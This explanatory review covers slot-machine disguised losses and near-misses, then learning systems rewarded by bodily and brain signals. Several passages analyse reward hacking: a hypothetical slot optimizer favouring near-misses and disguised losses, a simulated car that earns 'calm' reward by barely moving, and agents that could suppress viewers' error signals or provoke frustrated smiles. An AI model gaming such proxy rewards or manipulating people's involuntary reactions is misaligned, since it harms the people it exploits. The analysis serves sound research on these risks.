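Many video slot machines accept bets on several lines at once. Suppose someone bets 10 cents on each of nine lines, 90 cents in all, and one line pays 30 cents. The player has lost 60 cents, but the machine highlights the matching symbols, counts up the 30 cents and plays a jingle, whereas it goes quiet when no line pays.

In *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) calculated how often such losses occur in the game *Lucky Larry's Lobstermania* by going through all 259,440,000 possible results for each number of lines played.

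| Lines played | Real wins | Disguised losses | Plain losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 9 | 12.2% | 13.7% | 74.1% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

Someone who plays one line gets a celebration on about one spin in 20. With 15 lines, the rate rises to about one in three, and more than half of those celebrations are for spins that lost the player money. At least some designers understood the effect. Dixon and colleagues quote one at Silicon Gaming, who told the researcher Natasha Schüll that "positive reinforcement hides loss".

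To measure the reaction, the researchers rewired a real *Lobstermania* machine so that it marked the moment of each result on the sensor recordings. Students who had not played slot machines in the past year bet $3.75 a spin on all 15 lines, using money the researchers gave them. Among the 40 novices with usable sweat recordings, skin conductance responses to disguised losses were similar to those for real wins, and both were larger than those for plain losses. But heart rate slowed more after real wins than after disguised or plain losses, which had similar effects.

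The students may not have believed that they had won. Lights and music could raise arousal by themselves, and the experiment did not separate their effect from the effect of believing in a win. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, came closer to separating the two by removing the sound. They recruited most of their 96 players at the entrance to a slot-machine venue. Each played 200 spins with sound and 200 without, and both sessions contained 28 real wins, 28 disguised losses and 144 plain losses.

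Skin conductance responses were larger with the sound on, and players rated that session as more arousing. Of the 91 who stated a preference, 66 chose the session with sound. Players estimated that they had won more than they bet an average of 33 times in the silent session and 36 times in the one with sound. Both estimates were too high, and sound increased the overestimate.

Players did not rate the session with sound as more pleasant, even though most preferred it. Sound had no detectable effect on heart rate, and hearts slowed after both disguised losses and real wins, so heart rate did not separate the two as it had among the novices. Skin conductance also did not rise reliably more after celebrated results than after plain losses, which were silent in both sessions. Sound may therefore have made the whole session more arousing, as well as disguising some of its losses.

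Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, replaced the jingle after disguised losses with an unpleasant sound. They also played this sound after plain losses in one experiment (73 students) but not in the other (70 students). With the usual jingle, players paused after a disguised loss for almost as long as after a small win. The unpleasant sound widened the gap between these pauses. The money was the same in both versions, so the presentation must have caused the change.

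The sound did less to correct people's beliefs about how often they had won. Students in the first experiment had 27 real wins in each session. Those who started with the jingle estimated 50 wins, then 38 after switching to the unpleasant sound. But those who started with the unpleasant sound estimated 46, then 44 with the jingle. The second experiment had the same pattern. A player can thus react to a disguised loss more as a loss and still overestimate how often they won.

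### The brain's response to a disguised loss

A game can disguise a loss as a win without sound. In *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward positivity event-related potential*, Myles, Carter and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG from 32 people who rarely gambled while they played a silent game in which every bet cost 90 credits across nine lines. The researchers looked for the reward positivity, a rise in voltage at the front and centre of the scalp between about 200 and 350 milliseconds after a person sees a good result. It peaked at 242 milliseconds, well before a skin conductance response would have begun.

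| Credits paid out | Net result | Reward positivity, in microvolts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −90 | 3.78 |
| 30 | −60 | 7.31 |
| 50 | −40 | 7.98 |
| 130 | +40 | 8.31 |
| 150 | +60 | 8.27 |
| 450 | +360 | 9.67 |

The response rose by about 3.5 microvolts between no payout and a payout of 30 credits. It differed by only about 0.3 microvolts between losing 40 credits and winning 40, which was too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero. On this measure, whether the screen displayed a payout mattered far more than whether the player made money.

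Before each bet, players also chose between two games with identical odds. They switched games after 33 per cent of plain losses, 24 per cent of disguised losses and 18 per cent of small wins. Disguised losses resembled wins less in players' behaviour than in their brain responses.

Myles and colleagues discuss other explanations. Losing 40 credits is better than losing 90, and because everyone had to make 360 bets, some players may have been trying to limit their losses and so saw a partial refund as success. Earlier experiments are evidence against this, since people who break even usually show little or no reward positivity when a win was possible. But a disguised loss also put a different number on the screen, and the brain may have responded partly to that. In an earlier card game by Peterburs and colleagues, payouts smaller than the stake seemed instead to produce a response like that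 for losses. The card game lacked the slot machine's display, which may explain the different result.

Myles and colleagues also cite an analysis by Leino and colleagues of 8,636 customer accounts at a Norwegian state-owned gambling company. Customers were more likely to end a session after a plain loss than after a loss disguised as a win. The accounts contain no bodily measurements, so they cannot show whether arousal was the reason.

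### Whether near-misses keep people playing

Arousal matters more if it changes what people do. The evidence on near-misses seems to conflict, partly because researchers have measured different kinds of behaviour.

*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) found only weak evidence that near-misses make people play more times in total, as the psychologist B. F. Skinner had suggested in 1953. In one of the most cited experiments, by Côté and colleagues, people played longer if near-misses continued after the wins had stopped. But in the first part of that experiment, a near-miss meant a 75 per cent chance of a win on the next spin, so players had learned that near-misses predicted wins, which they don't in a casino.

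They then ran their own tests. Eight pigeons pecked a white circle to set off three lights, and three reds meant food. Once the pigeons had learned this, the researchers stopped the food and replaced the winning pattern with either a near-miss, in which the first two lights were red, or a "far miss", in which the last two were. The pigeons pecked an average of 613 times with near-misses and 784 times with far misses. In a version that used blue for the losing lights, the averages were 678 and 573. The two differences were in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant.

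In the human version, each play cost 5 cents and one in five won 40 cents. After 300 plays the wins stopped, and players could leave with their money whenever they liked. Of 296 students, 178 played long enough to reach this stage. Those who saw near-misses in place of wins did not play significantly more than those who saw far misses.

A third experiment cast doubt on the test. Another eight pigeons learned that a coloured light meant food, and pecked eagerly at the light even though pecking it earned them nothing. When the food stopped, the birds worked no harder if the light appeared 80 per cent of the time than if it appeared 20 per cent of the time. This might mean that exciting signals don't prolong play, or that counting responses after rewards stop is a poor way to test this. Pisklak and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable at best, which weakens both the earlier positive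 results and their own negative ones.

Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2023) measured what people did on the next spin. They preregistered their experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. Volunteers played an online three-reel slot machine on which a third of spins were near-misses.

| Players | What the researchers measured | After near-misses, compared with other losses |
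|---|---|---|
| 169 | Ratings | Keener to continue, and more positive |
| 148 | Ratings, repeated | More positive again |
| 170 | Time before the next spin | Faster |
| 172 | Size of the next bet | Larger |

Palmer (2022), in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, explains that the speed experiment aimed to replicate the result from the 122 Waterloo players, and the ratings experiments those of Clark and colleagues. The speed and motivation results were as expected, but the positive ratings were not, because Clark and colleagues had found near-misses unpleasant and the researchers had predicted the same. Luke Clark worked on both studies, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the difference. The disclosure form for the published version, *The Near-Miss Effect in Online Slot Machine Gambling*, reports that the researchers changed their plan once, switching to a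 different statistical test because the bet sizes were too unevenly distributed for the planned one.

These results can all be true. A player could spin faster after each near-miss and still stop after the same number of spins, having lost the money sooner. Larger bets would increase the loss without adding spins. The studies also made different comparisons. A far miss in Pisklak and colleagues' game still had two red lights out of three, so anyone who reacts to the number of winning symbols rather than their order would react to both near-misses and far misses. Their game also paid out more than it cost until the wins stopped, which no casino game does.

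Scratch cards offer a similar contrast. In a preregistered experiment by Stange and Dixon, near-misses increased people's urge to gamble but not the rate at which they bought more cards, according to FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in a database of replications. Near-misses thus seem to change how people feel and how they make the next bet, but it is much less certain that they make a session longer. Most of these participants were not problem gamblers, and Pisklak says in the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling* that other researchers should test that group in particular.

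### Video games

Video games can raise arousal with no money at stake. Dixon and colleagues review several experiments in which people played with the sound on or off. In one, players had higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol when the music was on. In another, sound raised heart rate and skin conductance. In a third, which used a version of the shooter *Half-Life 2*, sound changed players' ratings of the game but not their skin conductance or facial muscle activity. That experiment averaged the signals over whole stretches of play, which could have hidden brief reactions to particular events.

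Opening a loot box resembles a slot-machine spin because a player pays, waits and then sees a random prize. A designer could add a near-miss by letting a rare item roll past just before the box reveals a common one. But the prizes are usually items for use in the game, not money, and the slot-machine experiments cannot show how strongly people react to them. Measuring skin conductance as players open common and rare prizes would test this more directly.

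A sudden scare in a horror game can trigger the same startle reflex as the bursts of noise used in laboratory experiments. But those experiments don't show how the reaction changes over an evening of play, when a player has chosen to be frightened and has begun to guess where the next scare will come.

### What a reward for arousal would favour

Suppose a learning system controlled the results of the simulated slot machine that Dixon and colleagues used with 65 players, and was rewarded according to the players' skin conductance. In the study, classic near-misses made up a tenth of the spins but an estimated 55 per cent or so of the total skin-conductance response. This estimate multiplies each result's average response by how often it occurred, and excludes the jackpot and the 12 near-misses of other kinds. If the averages held, the system would gain another 0.77 microsiemens each time it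 replaced a small win with a near-miss, and the player would win nothing on that spin.

These averages might not hold, because reactions can habituate. Dixon and colleagues found no significant drop in the response to near-misses between the first and second halves of the session, but the jackpot in the middle may have kept the response from fading. Players can also leave, which is a stronger limit. A system that never let anyone win would eventually lose the person whose sweat it depended on, so its reward would favor keeping some wins, much as the invented game kept its puzzles.

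The same system would also be rewarded for disguised losses, which raised skin conductance about as much as real wins did. Paying people more than they had bet would therefore add little to its reward. Adding a reward for long pauses between spins would help with near-misses, which people hurry past, but not with disguised losses, after which people pause about as long as they do after a small win. Switching to the reward positivity wouldn't solve the problem either, because Myles and colleagues found that it barely differed between small wins and small losses with a payout.

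People invented both features, and the experiments used machines that already had them, so they show that a display can trigger these reactions, but not that a learning system would come up with such a display. How hard that would be depends on what the system controls. A system that could only change colours and music might never produce a near-miss. But ordinary reels already produce near-misses by chance, so a system that could adjust the table behind a virtual reel would only have to learn to make them more common.

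## Learning systems trained on people's bodily signals

Researchers have trained learning systems on people's brain signals, facial expressions, laughter and pulse. Whether such a system could gain by provoking reactions depends mostly on the person's role. In some experiments, a person watches an agent (a program that takes actions) play a game or move a robot arm, and the person's reaction serves as a score for the agent's performance. In others, the system does something to the person, such as telling a joke, and is rewarded if the person laughs.

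### People who grade an agent

When someone notices a mistake, the voltages on their scalp change in a typical way. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes this error-related potential as a dip 80 to 300 milliseconds after the mistake and a peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. It occurs in people who make a mistake and in people who only watch one.

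Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, used this signal to help an agent learn its way through a maze. Five people watched silently while the agent moved once every 1.5 seconds. In the simplest version, the signal became a reward in three steps:

1. Software filtered the EEG and cut out the 800 milliseconds that belonged to each move.
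2. A classifier, trained on moves that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong, labelled each piece "error" or "no error".
3. The agent lost reward for every "error", on top of the reward the game gave for reaching the target.

The classifier scored 0.89 on the maze, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It still scored 0.81 on the maze when the researchers trained it only on another game, in which a cart catches falling eggs. This transfer matters because people may not yet know which moves are right in a new task.

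Grading every move took about 2,070 judgments per person. Xu and colleagues cut this to about 506 by having people watch 20 games before the training began. A second program learned from those brain signals to predict a reward for any move, and in game number *n* the agent received

$$\text{total reward} = \text{game reward} + 3e^{-n/80} \times \text{predicted human reward}$$

The weight on the brain signals starts near 3 and falls to 0.15 by game 240, so they speed up early learning but have little effect on the agent's final behavior. Agents trained with the signals learned about 2.25 times as fast as agents trained without them.

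In the same paper, which lists twelve participants, the classifier recognised 77 per cent of mistakes in which the agent moved to a wrong square and 72 per cent of those in which it wrongly stayed put. If that small difference is real, an agent trained this way is penalised slightly less often for wrongly staying put.

People's facial reactions can also be used to judge how well an agent is doing. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid participants in proportion to the taxi's earnings so that they would care how it did. They told participants only that they were recording reactions for research, so participants had no reason to make faces deliberately to help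 the taxi.

Software measured facial movements and nods from the video, and a neural network learned which reactions went with which event. The network could then rank passengers, roadblocks and cars by value better than chance from the reactions alone. When six of the researchers tried the same task by watching the videos, they averaged only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In a preliminary live test with ten new viewers, the taxi did better than random driving with nine of them.

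Blood flow in the brain has proved harder to use. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 people to watch or operate a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game *Flappy Bird* while an fNIRS headband recorded the front of the brain. The researchers made the watched agents fail in some episodes, then trained classifiers to sort performance into two levels (good or bad) or three (good, poor or worst). The scores below are averages over the six conditions on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

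| Whose brain signals the classifier had to read | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| People whose other data it had trained on | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| New people | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| New people, after adjustment on some of their data | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The classifiers were no better than guessing on new people. The scores also depend on the analysis. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported scores of 77 per cent for two levels and 72 per cent for three, apparently from the same 25 people.

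No agent learned anything in those two papers. One did in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, where Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. They tried using the decoded signal in three ways. Adjusting the agent's estimate of an action's long-run reward helped most. Choosing which past experiences the agent should study more helped a little. Adjusting the reward itself made almost no difference.

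The brain signal helped, but not as a reward. The researchers scaled each adjustment to the quantity it changed, and a long-run estimate adds up many steps of reward, so the change to the reward may have been too small to matter. When they deliberately corrupted the decoded signal, the gains shrank, which suggests that the signal had caused them. However, the classifier learned to recognise whether the robot was doing well by the standards of near-optimal programs, and the researchers did not ask the participants how well they thought it was doing.

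### Why grading reveals little about provocation

In the 2026 fNIRS study and the faster version of the maze experiment, the agents learned from recordings of people's signals. The people had already finished reacting, so nothing the agents learned could change what they felt.

Even in the live tests, the agents had few ways to affect anyone. The maze agent could only move in four directions and could not make a sudden noise. The taxi also had less incentive to provoke reactions, because it treated them as evidence rather than as rewards. It used people's faces to infer which of the six possible rankings of passengers, roadblocks and parked cars was most likely correct, and then drove in a way that suited that ranking. If a spectacular crash made someone laugh, the taxi might have drawn the wrong conclusion about crashes, but the laugh itself was not a reward, whereas a taxi rewarded for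 smiles would have had a reason to crash again.

An agent penalized whenever a viewer's brain registers an error could gain by suppressing that reaction, either by making its errors harder to notice or by boring the viewer. Some of Santaniello and colleagues' participants described watching the lander and the bird as "boring". If boredom weakens the error signal, a dull agent would be penalized less for its mistakes. None of these experiments looked for such behavior, and agents that could only play a simple game had little chance of learning it.

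Cui and colleagues point out a more direct misuse. Someone could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, and use those reactions to make the messages more persuasive. The system would then be using people's reactions to change them, rather than to learn how well it had done some other task.

### Machines that try to make people smile

*The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) describes an early case, a 2011 act in which Heather Knight's small humanoid robot told jokes written by people, tracked the audience's reaction with cameras and chose the next joke based on that reaction. The review suggests that audiences at such shows may have been partly judging the novelty of a robot on stage. If so, a system that learned from their laughter would have attributed some of the novelty's effect to its jokes.

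Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018), in *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, tested whether learning from laughter makes a robot funnier. Their robot had 108 jokes of three types, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds, some of which it could combine. Its reward was the average of a smile score and an audible laughter score, measured from the punchline onwards. It tried each category of action once, then 90 per cent of the time chose the category that had worked best, and otherwise chose one at random. Each of 24 students saw 25 actions from this robot and 25 from one that always chose at random.

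Over both sessions, the learning robot raised the reward by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The p-value printed beside this result, .022, doesn't fit those figures or the paper's conclusion that there was no effect. The learning robot did better when the researchers compared only first sessions, with 12 students in each group. They chose this comparison after noticing that students' amusement hardly changed when the robots were swapped.

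The robot learned to repeat itself. It used one category of action at least seven times in 88 per cent of cases, against 17 per cent for the random robot. The students did not rate it higher for this in their questionnaires, and on some questions they rated the random robot higher, perhaps because it was more varied. When asked which version they preferred, 54 per cent chose whichever they had seen last. This is a mild example of people's reactions differing from their considered judgments. It isn't provocation, since the robot was meant to make people laugh, but a reward based on laughter gave it no sign that people also liked variety.

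A tutor's smiles are supposed to serve something else. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, placed a furry robot in three preschool classrooms for two months, where it helped children aged three to five play a Spanish vocabulary game. A phone estimated each child's valence (from −100 to 100) and engagement (from 0 to 100) from their face, and the robot's reward was

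$$\text{reward} = 0.4 \times \frac{\text{valence} + 100}{2} + 0.6 \times \text{engagement}$$

The robot learned when to act excited, thoughtful, frustrated, amused or tired, or to do nothing. The analysis included 18 of the 34 children, nine with the learning robot and nine with a robot that never changed. Between the first and last sessions, valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 points with the unchanging one.

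The learning robot may have pleased the children more than the fixed one just because it acted gloomy less often. The fixed robot mirrored the child's mood, with a bias towards negative emotion when the child made a mistake or stopped playing. The learning robot started from the same rules but chose its responses at random three quarters of the time in its first session, and a quarter of the time from the third session on. The study did not include a robot that always chose at random, which would have been a useful comparison. The learned rules differed greatly from child to child, but they had not settled after seven sessions of a few minutes each. With 24 situations and seven possible responses to learn about, chance alone could have made them differ.

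One of the robot's behaviours resembled provocation. After it yawned, children's valence went up and their engagement went down, so a robot rewarded only for pleasant expressions could have increased its reward by yawning throughout the lesson. The actual reward gave engagement a weight of 0.6 and valence a weight of 0.2, so yawning would have increased it only if valence rose more than three times as much as engagement fell. Gordon and colleagues tested the children's Spanish and found that they had learned some words, but did not compare the two groups, so we can't tell whether the happier children learned more.

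The best check on whether smiles meant anything comes from *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018), which started with a program that sketches cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. The researchers showed 334 sketches to 28 people, recorded their faces by webcam and trained a response model to predict the expressions a sketch would produce. Another network then learned to alter the drawing program's internal description of a sketch so that the response model predicted more amusement and contentment, and less sadness and concentration. The resulting cats had whiskers and larger, smiling faces.

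New viewers looked more amused and less sad when they saw the tuned sketches than when they saw the originals. Some may only have been smiling back at a smiling cat, but another 79 people who had time to compare the sketches in pairs also preferred the tuned ones. They chose the tuned sketch 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times.

Jaques and colleagues argue that an AI system motivated by people's satisfaction is less likely to act against their interests. Their recordings show where this could go wrong, because the webcam measured facial expressions rather than satisfaction. One viewer smiled broadly at a drawing no better than a scribble. People also smiled at the idea of a machine that draws, and at their own faces in the webcam window. The drawing program could not exploit any of this because it could change only its drawings. A program that also controlled the page might have learned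 to enlarge the webcam window to get more smiles.

### A car trained on drivers' pulses

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) based an agent's reward on pulse signals from people who were neither grading the agent nor reacting to it. Four people each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When someone is startled or anxious, the body sends less blood to the skin and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks. A neural network learned to predict the size of this wave from the view through the windscreen. It predicted smaller waves, and so more stress, close to walls and in tight turns.

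The researchers then trained a simulated car with nobody in it, on the reward

$$\text{reward} = \lambda \times \text{task reward} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{predicted pulse size}$$

The task reward was for speed, distance or reaching a goal, with a large penalty for crashing. Since a bigger pulse wave means a calmer driver, the car earned more reward by avoiding situations that would have frightened a driver. With λ at 0.25, which put three quarters of the weight on the predicted pulse, the car learned faster and crashed less than with the task reward alone. It also did better than a car rewarded for keeping its distance from walls, which suggests that the network had learned more than distance from walls.

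When λ was very low, the car stayed safe by barely moving. This is the clearest case of reward hacking among these experiments, since a parked car earns the reward for predicted calm without getting anywhere. Rewarding calm instead of arousal removes the incentive to frighten people but creates an incentive to do very little. A companion robot rewarded for keeping its owner's pulse steady might do best by never saying anything interesting. McDuff and Kapoor also tried basing the reward entirely on the predicted pulse at first, then reducing its weight to 1 per cent by the hundredth episode. That car quickly learned not to crash.

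### What these experiments could have missed

None of the robots or drawing programs was found to provoke involuntary reactions in people. This is weak evidence that such systems don't, because few of them had the chance to learn how and the experiments were poorly suited to detecting it.

After its first pass through the categories, the joke robot made about two random choices in a session of 25 actions. The session was too short to test whether an unpleasant surprise gets a nervous laugh, or whether people still laugh the tenth time. The tutoring study lasted much longer, but each child spent only minutes at a time with the robot. The drawing program was trained once on recorded faces and was never adjusted using reactions to its new sketches. Its viewers' faces also showed more sadness the more sketches they had seen, so a longer experiment might have taught the program something different.

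The spider program did learn from live reactions, but its task was to frighten people. Its success therefore cannot show whether a system built for another purpose would also come to frighten them.

Studies with small groups can reliably detect only large effects. With 12 people in each group, a standard statistical test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.87 that the joke robot achieved in first sessions. Uncommon harms are even easier to miss. If one person in 20 reacted badly to a robot's behaviour, there would be a 54 per cent chance that a group of 12 included nobody who did.

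A larger sample wouldn't make it clearer what a smile means. Both Cui and colleagues and Jaques and colleagues cite research by Hoque and Picard in which people often smiled when they were frustrated. The software in the joke experiment recognised smiles and laughs correctly about 80 per cent of the time, but even perfect software would count a frustrated smile as a smile. A tutor that had learned to make children grin by exasperating them would therefore have appeared successful in its own records.

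## Images, text and video tuned to brain responses

Neuroscientists sometimes deliberately provoke a brain response to test their account of what one part of the brain responds to. If a picture designed to activate that part does so, the account is probably right. In earlier experiments people graded an agent by watching it, but here an optimizer changes what a person sees or reads and scores it by how the brain reacts. These results show how much control an optimizer can gain over a brain response. Like the spider program's success, they cannot show whether a system built for another purpose would start provoking people.

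This work began with monkeys. In the method that Pouya Bashivan and colleagues published in 2019, which *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* explains, researchers train a response model, a network that predicts how an animal's visual neurons fire. They use it to synthesise images that should excite chosen neurons, then show the animal those images to test whether they do. Carlos Ponce and colleagues published a live method in the same year, which *XDream* develops. It scores each image by how real neurons respond, and an evolutionary search generates new images from the best ones. Researchers still use this method. In the macaque experiments of *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, each image appeared for a tenth of a second, and the firing rate at one recording site determined which images the program tried next.

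Researchers can rarely put electrodes inside a person's brain, so most human experiments use fMRI or EEG. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* describes NeuroGen, which combines an image generator with a model that predicts how the human visual system responds to images. To find a starting point, it generates 100 pictures in each of 1,000 categories and keeps the categories with the best predicted responses.

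### Sentences and stories written for the brain

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, applied the idea to the language network, a set of brain regions, mostly on the left side, that respond to words and sentences. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through the language model GPT2-XL and fitted a response model that predicted the language network's activity from GPT2-XL's internal numbers. On sentences the response model had not trained on, its predictions correlated 0.38 with the measured activity, while noise in the recordings limited any model to about 0.56. The researchers then used it to score about 1.8 million sentences and kept the 250 with the highest predicted activity and the 250 with the lowest.

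Three new people read both sets, mixed in with the original sentences. The high-scoring sentences produced 85.7 per cent more activity than the originals, and the low-scoring ones 97.5 per cent less. When four other people read the sentences grouped by type, the differences shrank to 12.9 and 56.6 per cent, so the size of the effect depends a lot on how the sentences are presented.

The network responds most strongly to sentences that are odd but almost make sense. The highest-scoring sentences included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and "Buy sell signals remains a particular.", while "We were sitting on the couch." scored low. Complete nonsense, such as "LG'll obj you back suggested Git.", also gets a weak response, according to a summary for general readers published under the same title. A writing program rewarded for activity in this network would therefore learn to produce slightly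 garbled English. If its designers had taken the activity as a sign of interest, this would be a harmless form of provocation.

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, aimed at much smaller targets. They worked with single voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain, here 2.6 millimetres across. Three people had listened to about 20 hours of stories in a scanner, and the researchers fitted a response model to each voxel. Generative causal testing then took four steps:

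1. The researchers searched a large catalogue of short phrases for those with the highest predicted response in a voxel.
2. A language model summarised what the phrases had in common, for example "food preparation".
3. The language model GPT-4 wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on the summary for a different voxel.
4. The same three people read the stories on a screen in the scanner.

Of the 51 voxels tested, 41 responded more to their own paragraphs than to the others, when about half would have done so by chance. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, and the researchers estimated that the largest possible increase was between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels.

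The method could also partly distinguish neighbouring regions. Three regions respond to descriptions of places. Names of locations activated one of them more than the other two, and Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* gives Tokyo and Connecticut as examples. Descriptions of unappetising food activated another, but text written for the third activated all three. Antonello and colleagues also found no story that activated one part of the language network while reducing activity in the rest.

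Their second step also lets a person read a theme such as "food preparation" and judge whether a story about it is acceptable before anyone sees the story. Most optimizers produce no such description of what they are exploiting.

### Live loops with EEG

EEG is fast enough to steer an experiment image by image. In *The VEP Booster*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a closed loop around the brain's response to flicker. When a person watches an image flicker four times a second, EEG at the back of the head picks up a rhythm of the same frequency. The program scored each image by the strength of this rhythm and how clearly it stood out from background activity. It then made 20 new images from the two best and used the five most varied of the new ones in the next round. Eight rounds took about five hours.

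In the last round, the five participants' responses were on average 76.5 per cent stronger than their responses to natural images, with individual gains in the strength of the rhythm ranging from 28 to 132 per cent. The response was also unusually high at the start and declined slightly towards the end. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop after the start to adaptation and suggest that visual fatigue caused the later decline.

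Like the spider program, this system learned from live reactions and made them larger. The images did not need to mean anything to the viewer. The system's image generator had trained on pictures that varied in brightness, stripes and checkerboard patterns. A strong response to flicker does not show whether someone likes or fears what they see.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, worked with recognisable pictures. MindPilot does not try to make a response as large as possible. It searches for an image that evokes a chosen pattern of brain activity:

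$$u^* = \arg\max_u \; \text{sim}\big(f(g(u)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Here *g* stands for the brain, which turns an image *u* into an EEG recording, and *f* reduces that recording to a list of features. The list *y*<sub>target</sub> describes the response the researchers want, and sim measures how closely two lists agree, with 1 for a perfect match. The image *u*\* is the one with the closest match. The loop runs as follows:

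1. Show a few images, chosen at random in the first round.
2. Record the EEG response to each image and score its similarity to the target.
3. Update a surrogate, a simple statistical model that estimates the scores of images nobody has seen yet. Nobody can calculate from the brain itself which change to an image would raise the score, so the program relies on the surrogate's estimate.
4. Generate new images by blending the features of high-scoring ones and following the surrogate's estimate. Add some unused pictures so that the search doesn't get stuck.
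5. Show the new images and repeat.

Li and colleagues ran three kinds of test, and only one of them used live EEG.

| Test | What supplied the score | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | EEG predicted by a response model | Nobody live; models of 10 earlier volunteers | Average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 to 0.85 |
| Matching a memorised picture | Live EEG | 10 people, 6 of them in the correlation analysis | Images came to resemble the picture more, by people's own ratings |
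| Emotion | People's ratings | 10 people | Average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 |

The simulation has the most impressive numbers but is the weakest evidence about people. Its response model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.33 with real EEG, not far below 0.39, which Li and colleagues give as a conservative estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise. More than half of the gain in similarity came in the first step, which brought it to 0.74. The figure of 0.85 comes from the best step of each run, which is not necessarily the last.

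In the live task, participants memorised a picture for a minute and then watched new images for five seconds each. Their EEG steered the search, and they rated how closely each image resembled the one they remembered. The ratings rose over ten rounds and correlated with the EEG scores. The researchers left four people out of the correlation analysis because of poor recordings, but the study materials give no numerical threshold for exclusion. To keep the loop fast, they also skipped the usual procedure for removing traces of eye and muscle movements, so some of the score may have come from how people moved their eyes over an image. Repeating the task with someone else's EEG as the feedback would help to show how much the participant's own signal contributed.

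The emotion task was the only one about feelings, and it used participants' ratings instead of brain signals to guide the search. The ratings ran from 0 for sad or unpleasant to 1 for happy or pleasant, and the program searched for images with higher ratings. It found them, though people can rate a picture as cheerful without feeling much. The starting pool included pictures from standard psychological collections designed to evoke emotion. The same program would search for pictures that upset people if its goal were reversed, but Li and colleagues only tried to raise the ratings.

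*Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (Bellemare-Pepin, Thölke and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses EEG to change the look of a film. The program measures how irregular the viewer's brain signal has been over the past two seconds. An image generator redraws the film in one style, such as a pastel painting, when the irregularity is above the viewer's running average, and in another, such as fragmented neon shapes, when it is below. The further the irregularity is from the average, the stronger the effect.

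ReTiNA-Cinema, like Valve's AI Director, follows fixed rules and doesn't try to maximise anything, but it could still reinforce a reaction. If a busy style made the viewer's EEG more irregular, the program would keep that style on screen, at least until the running average rose to match. The demonstrations could not show this because they used prerecorded EEG, which doesn't change in response to the film.

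### TRIBE v2, a response model for video

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, present a response model from Meta that could replace the scanner. TRIBE v2 takes a video, its sound and a transcript of its speech. Three existing AI models turn these into numbers, twice for every second of the clip. Another network combines the numbers over a window of 100 seconds and predicts what an fMRI scan would show each second, at 20,484 points on the surface of the brain. The researchers also trained it to predict activity in eight deeper regions.

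TRIBE v2 was trained on about 450 hours of brain scans from 25 people and tested on 695 others. On the cleanest recordings, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the group's average response. A typical participant's own scan had roughly half that correlation with the average, because individual scans are noisy and people differ.

TRIBE v2's prediction scores were two to three times lower in the deeper regions of the brain than on the surface. To save memory, the model averages its video features across the whole frame, which discards information about where things are on the screen. d'Ascoli and colleagues expect this to harm its predictions for the first visual areas of the brain. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) set out to test this, along with how the model handles pitch and motion. TRIBE v2 also treats people as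 passive observers and does not model what they do.

Anyone can download TRIBE v2, and some marketing tools already build on it. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) found that a clip took 6 to 13 minutes to process on a graphics chip. Scoring 1,000 clips would therefore need no volunteers and roughly 100 to 220 hours of computing, which could be split across many machines. This makes TRIBE v2 a practical source of reward if its predictions are related to how people behave.

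### Whether predicted activity matches what people replay

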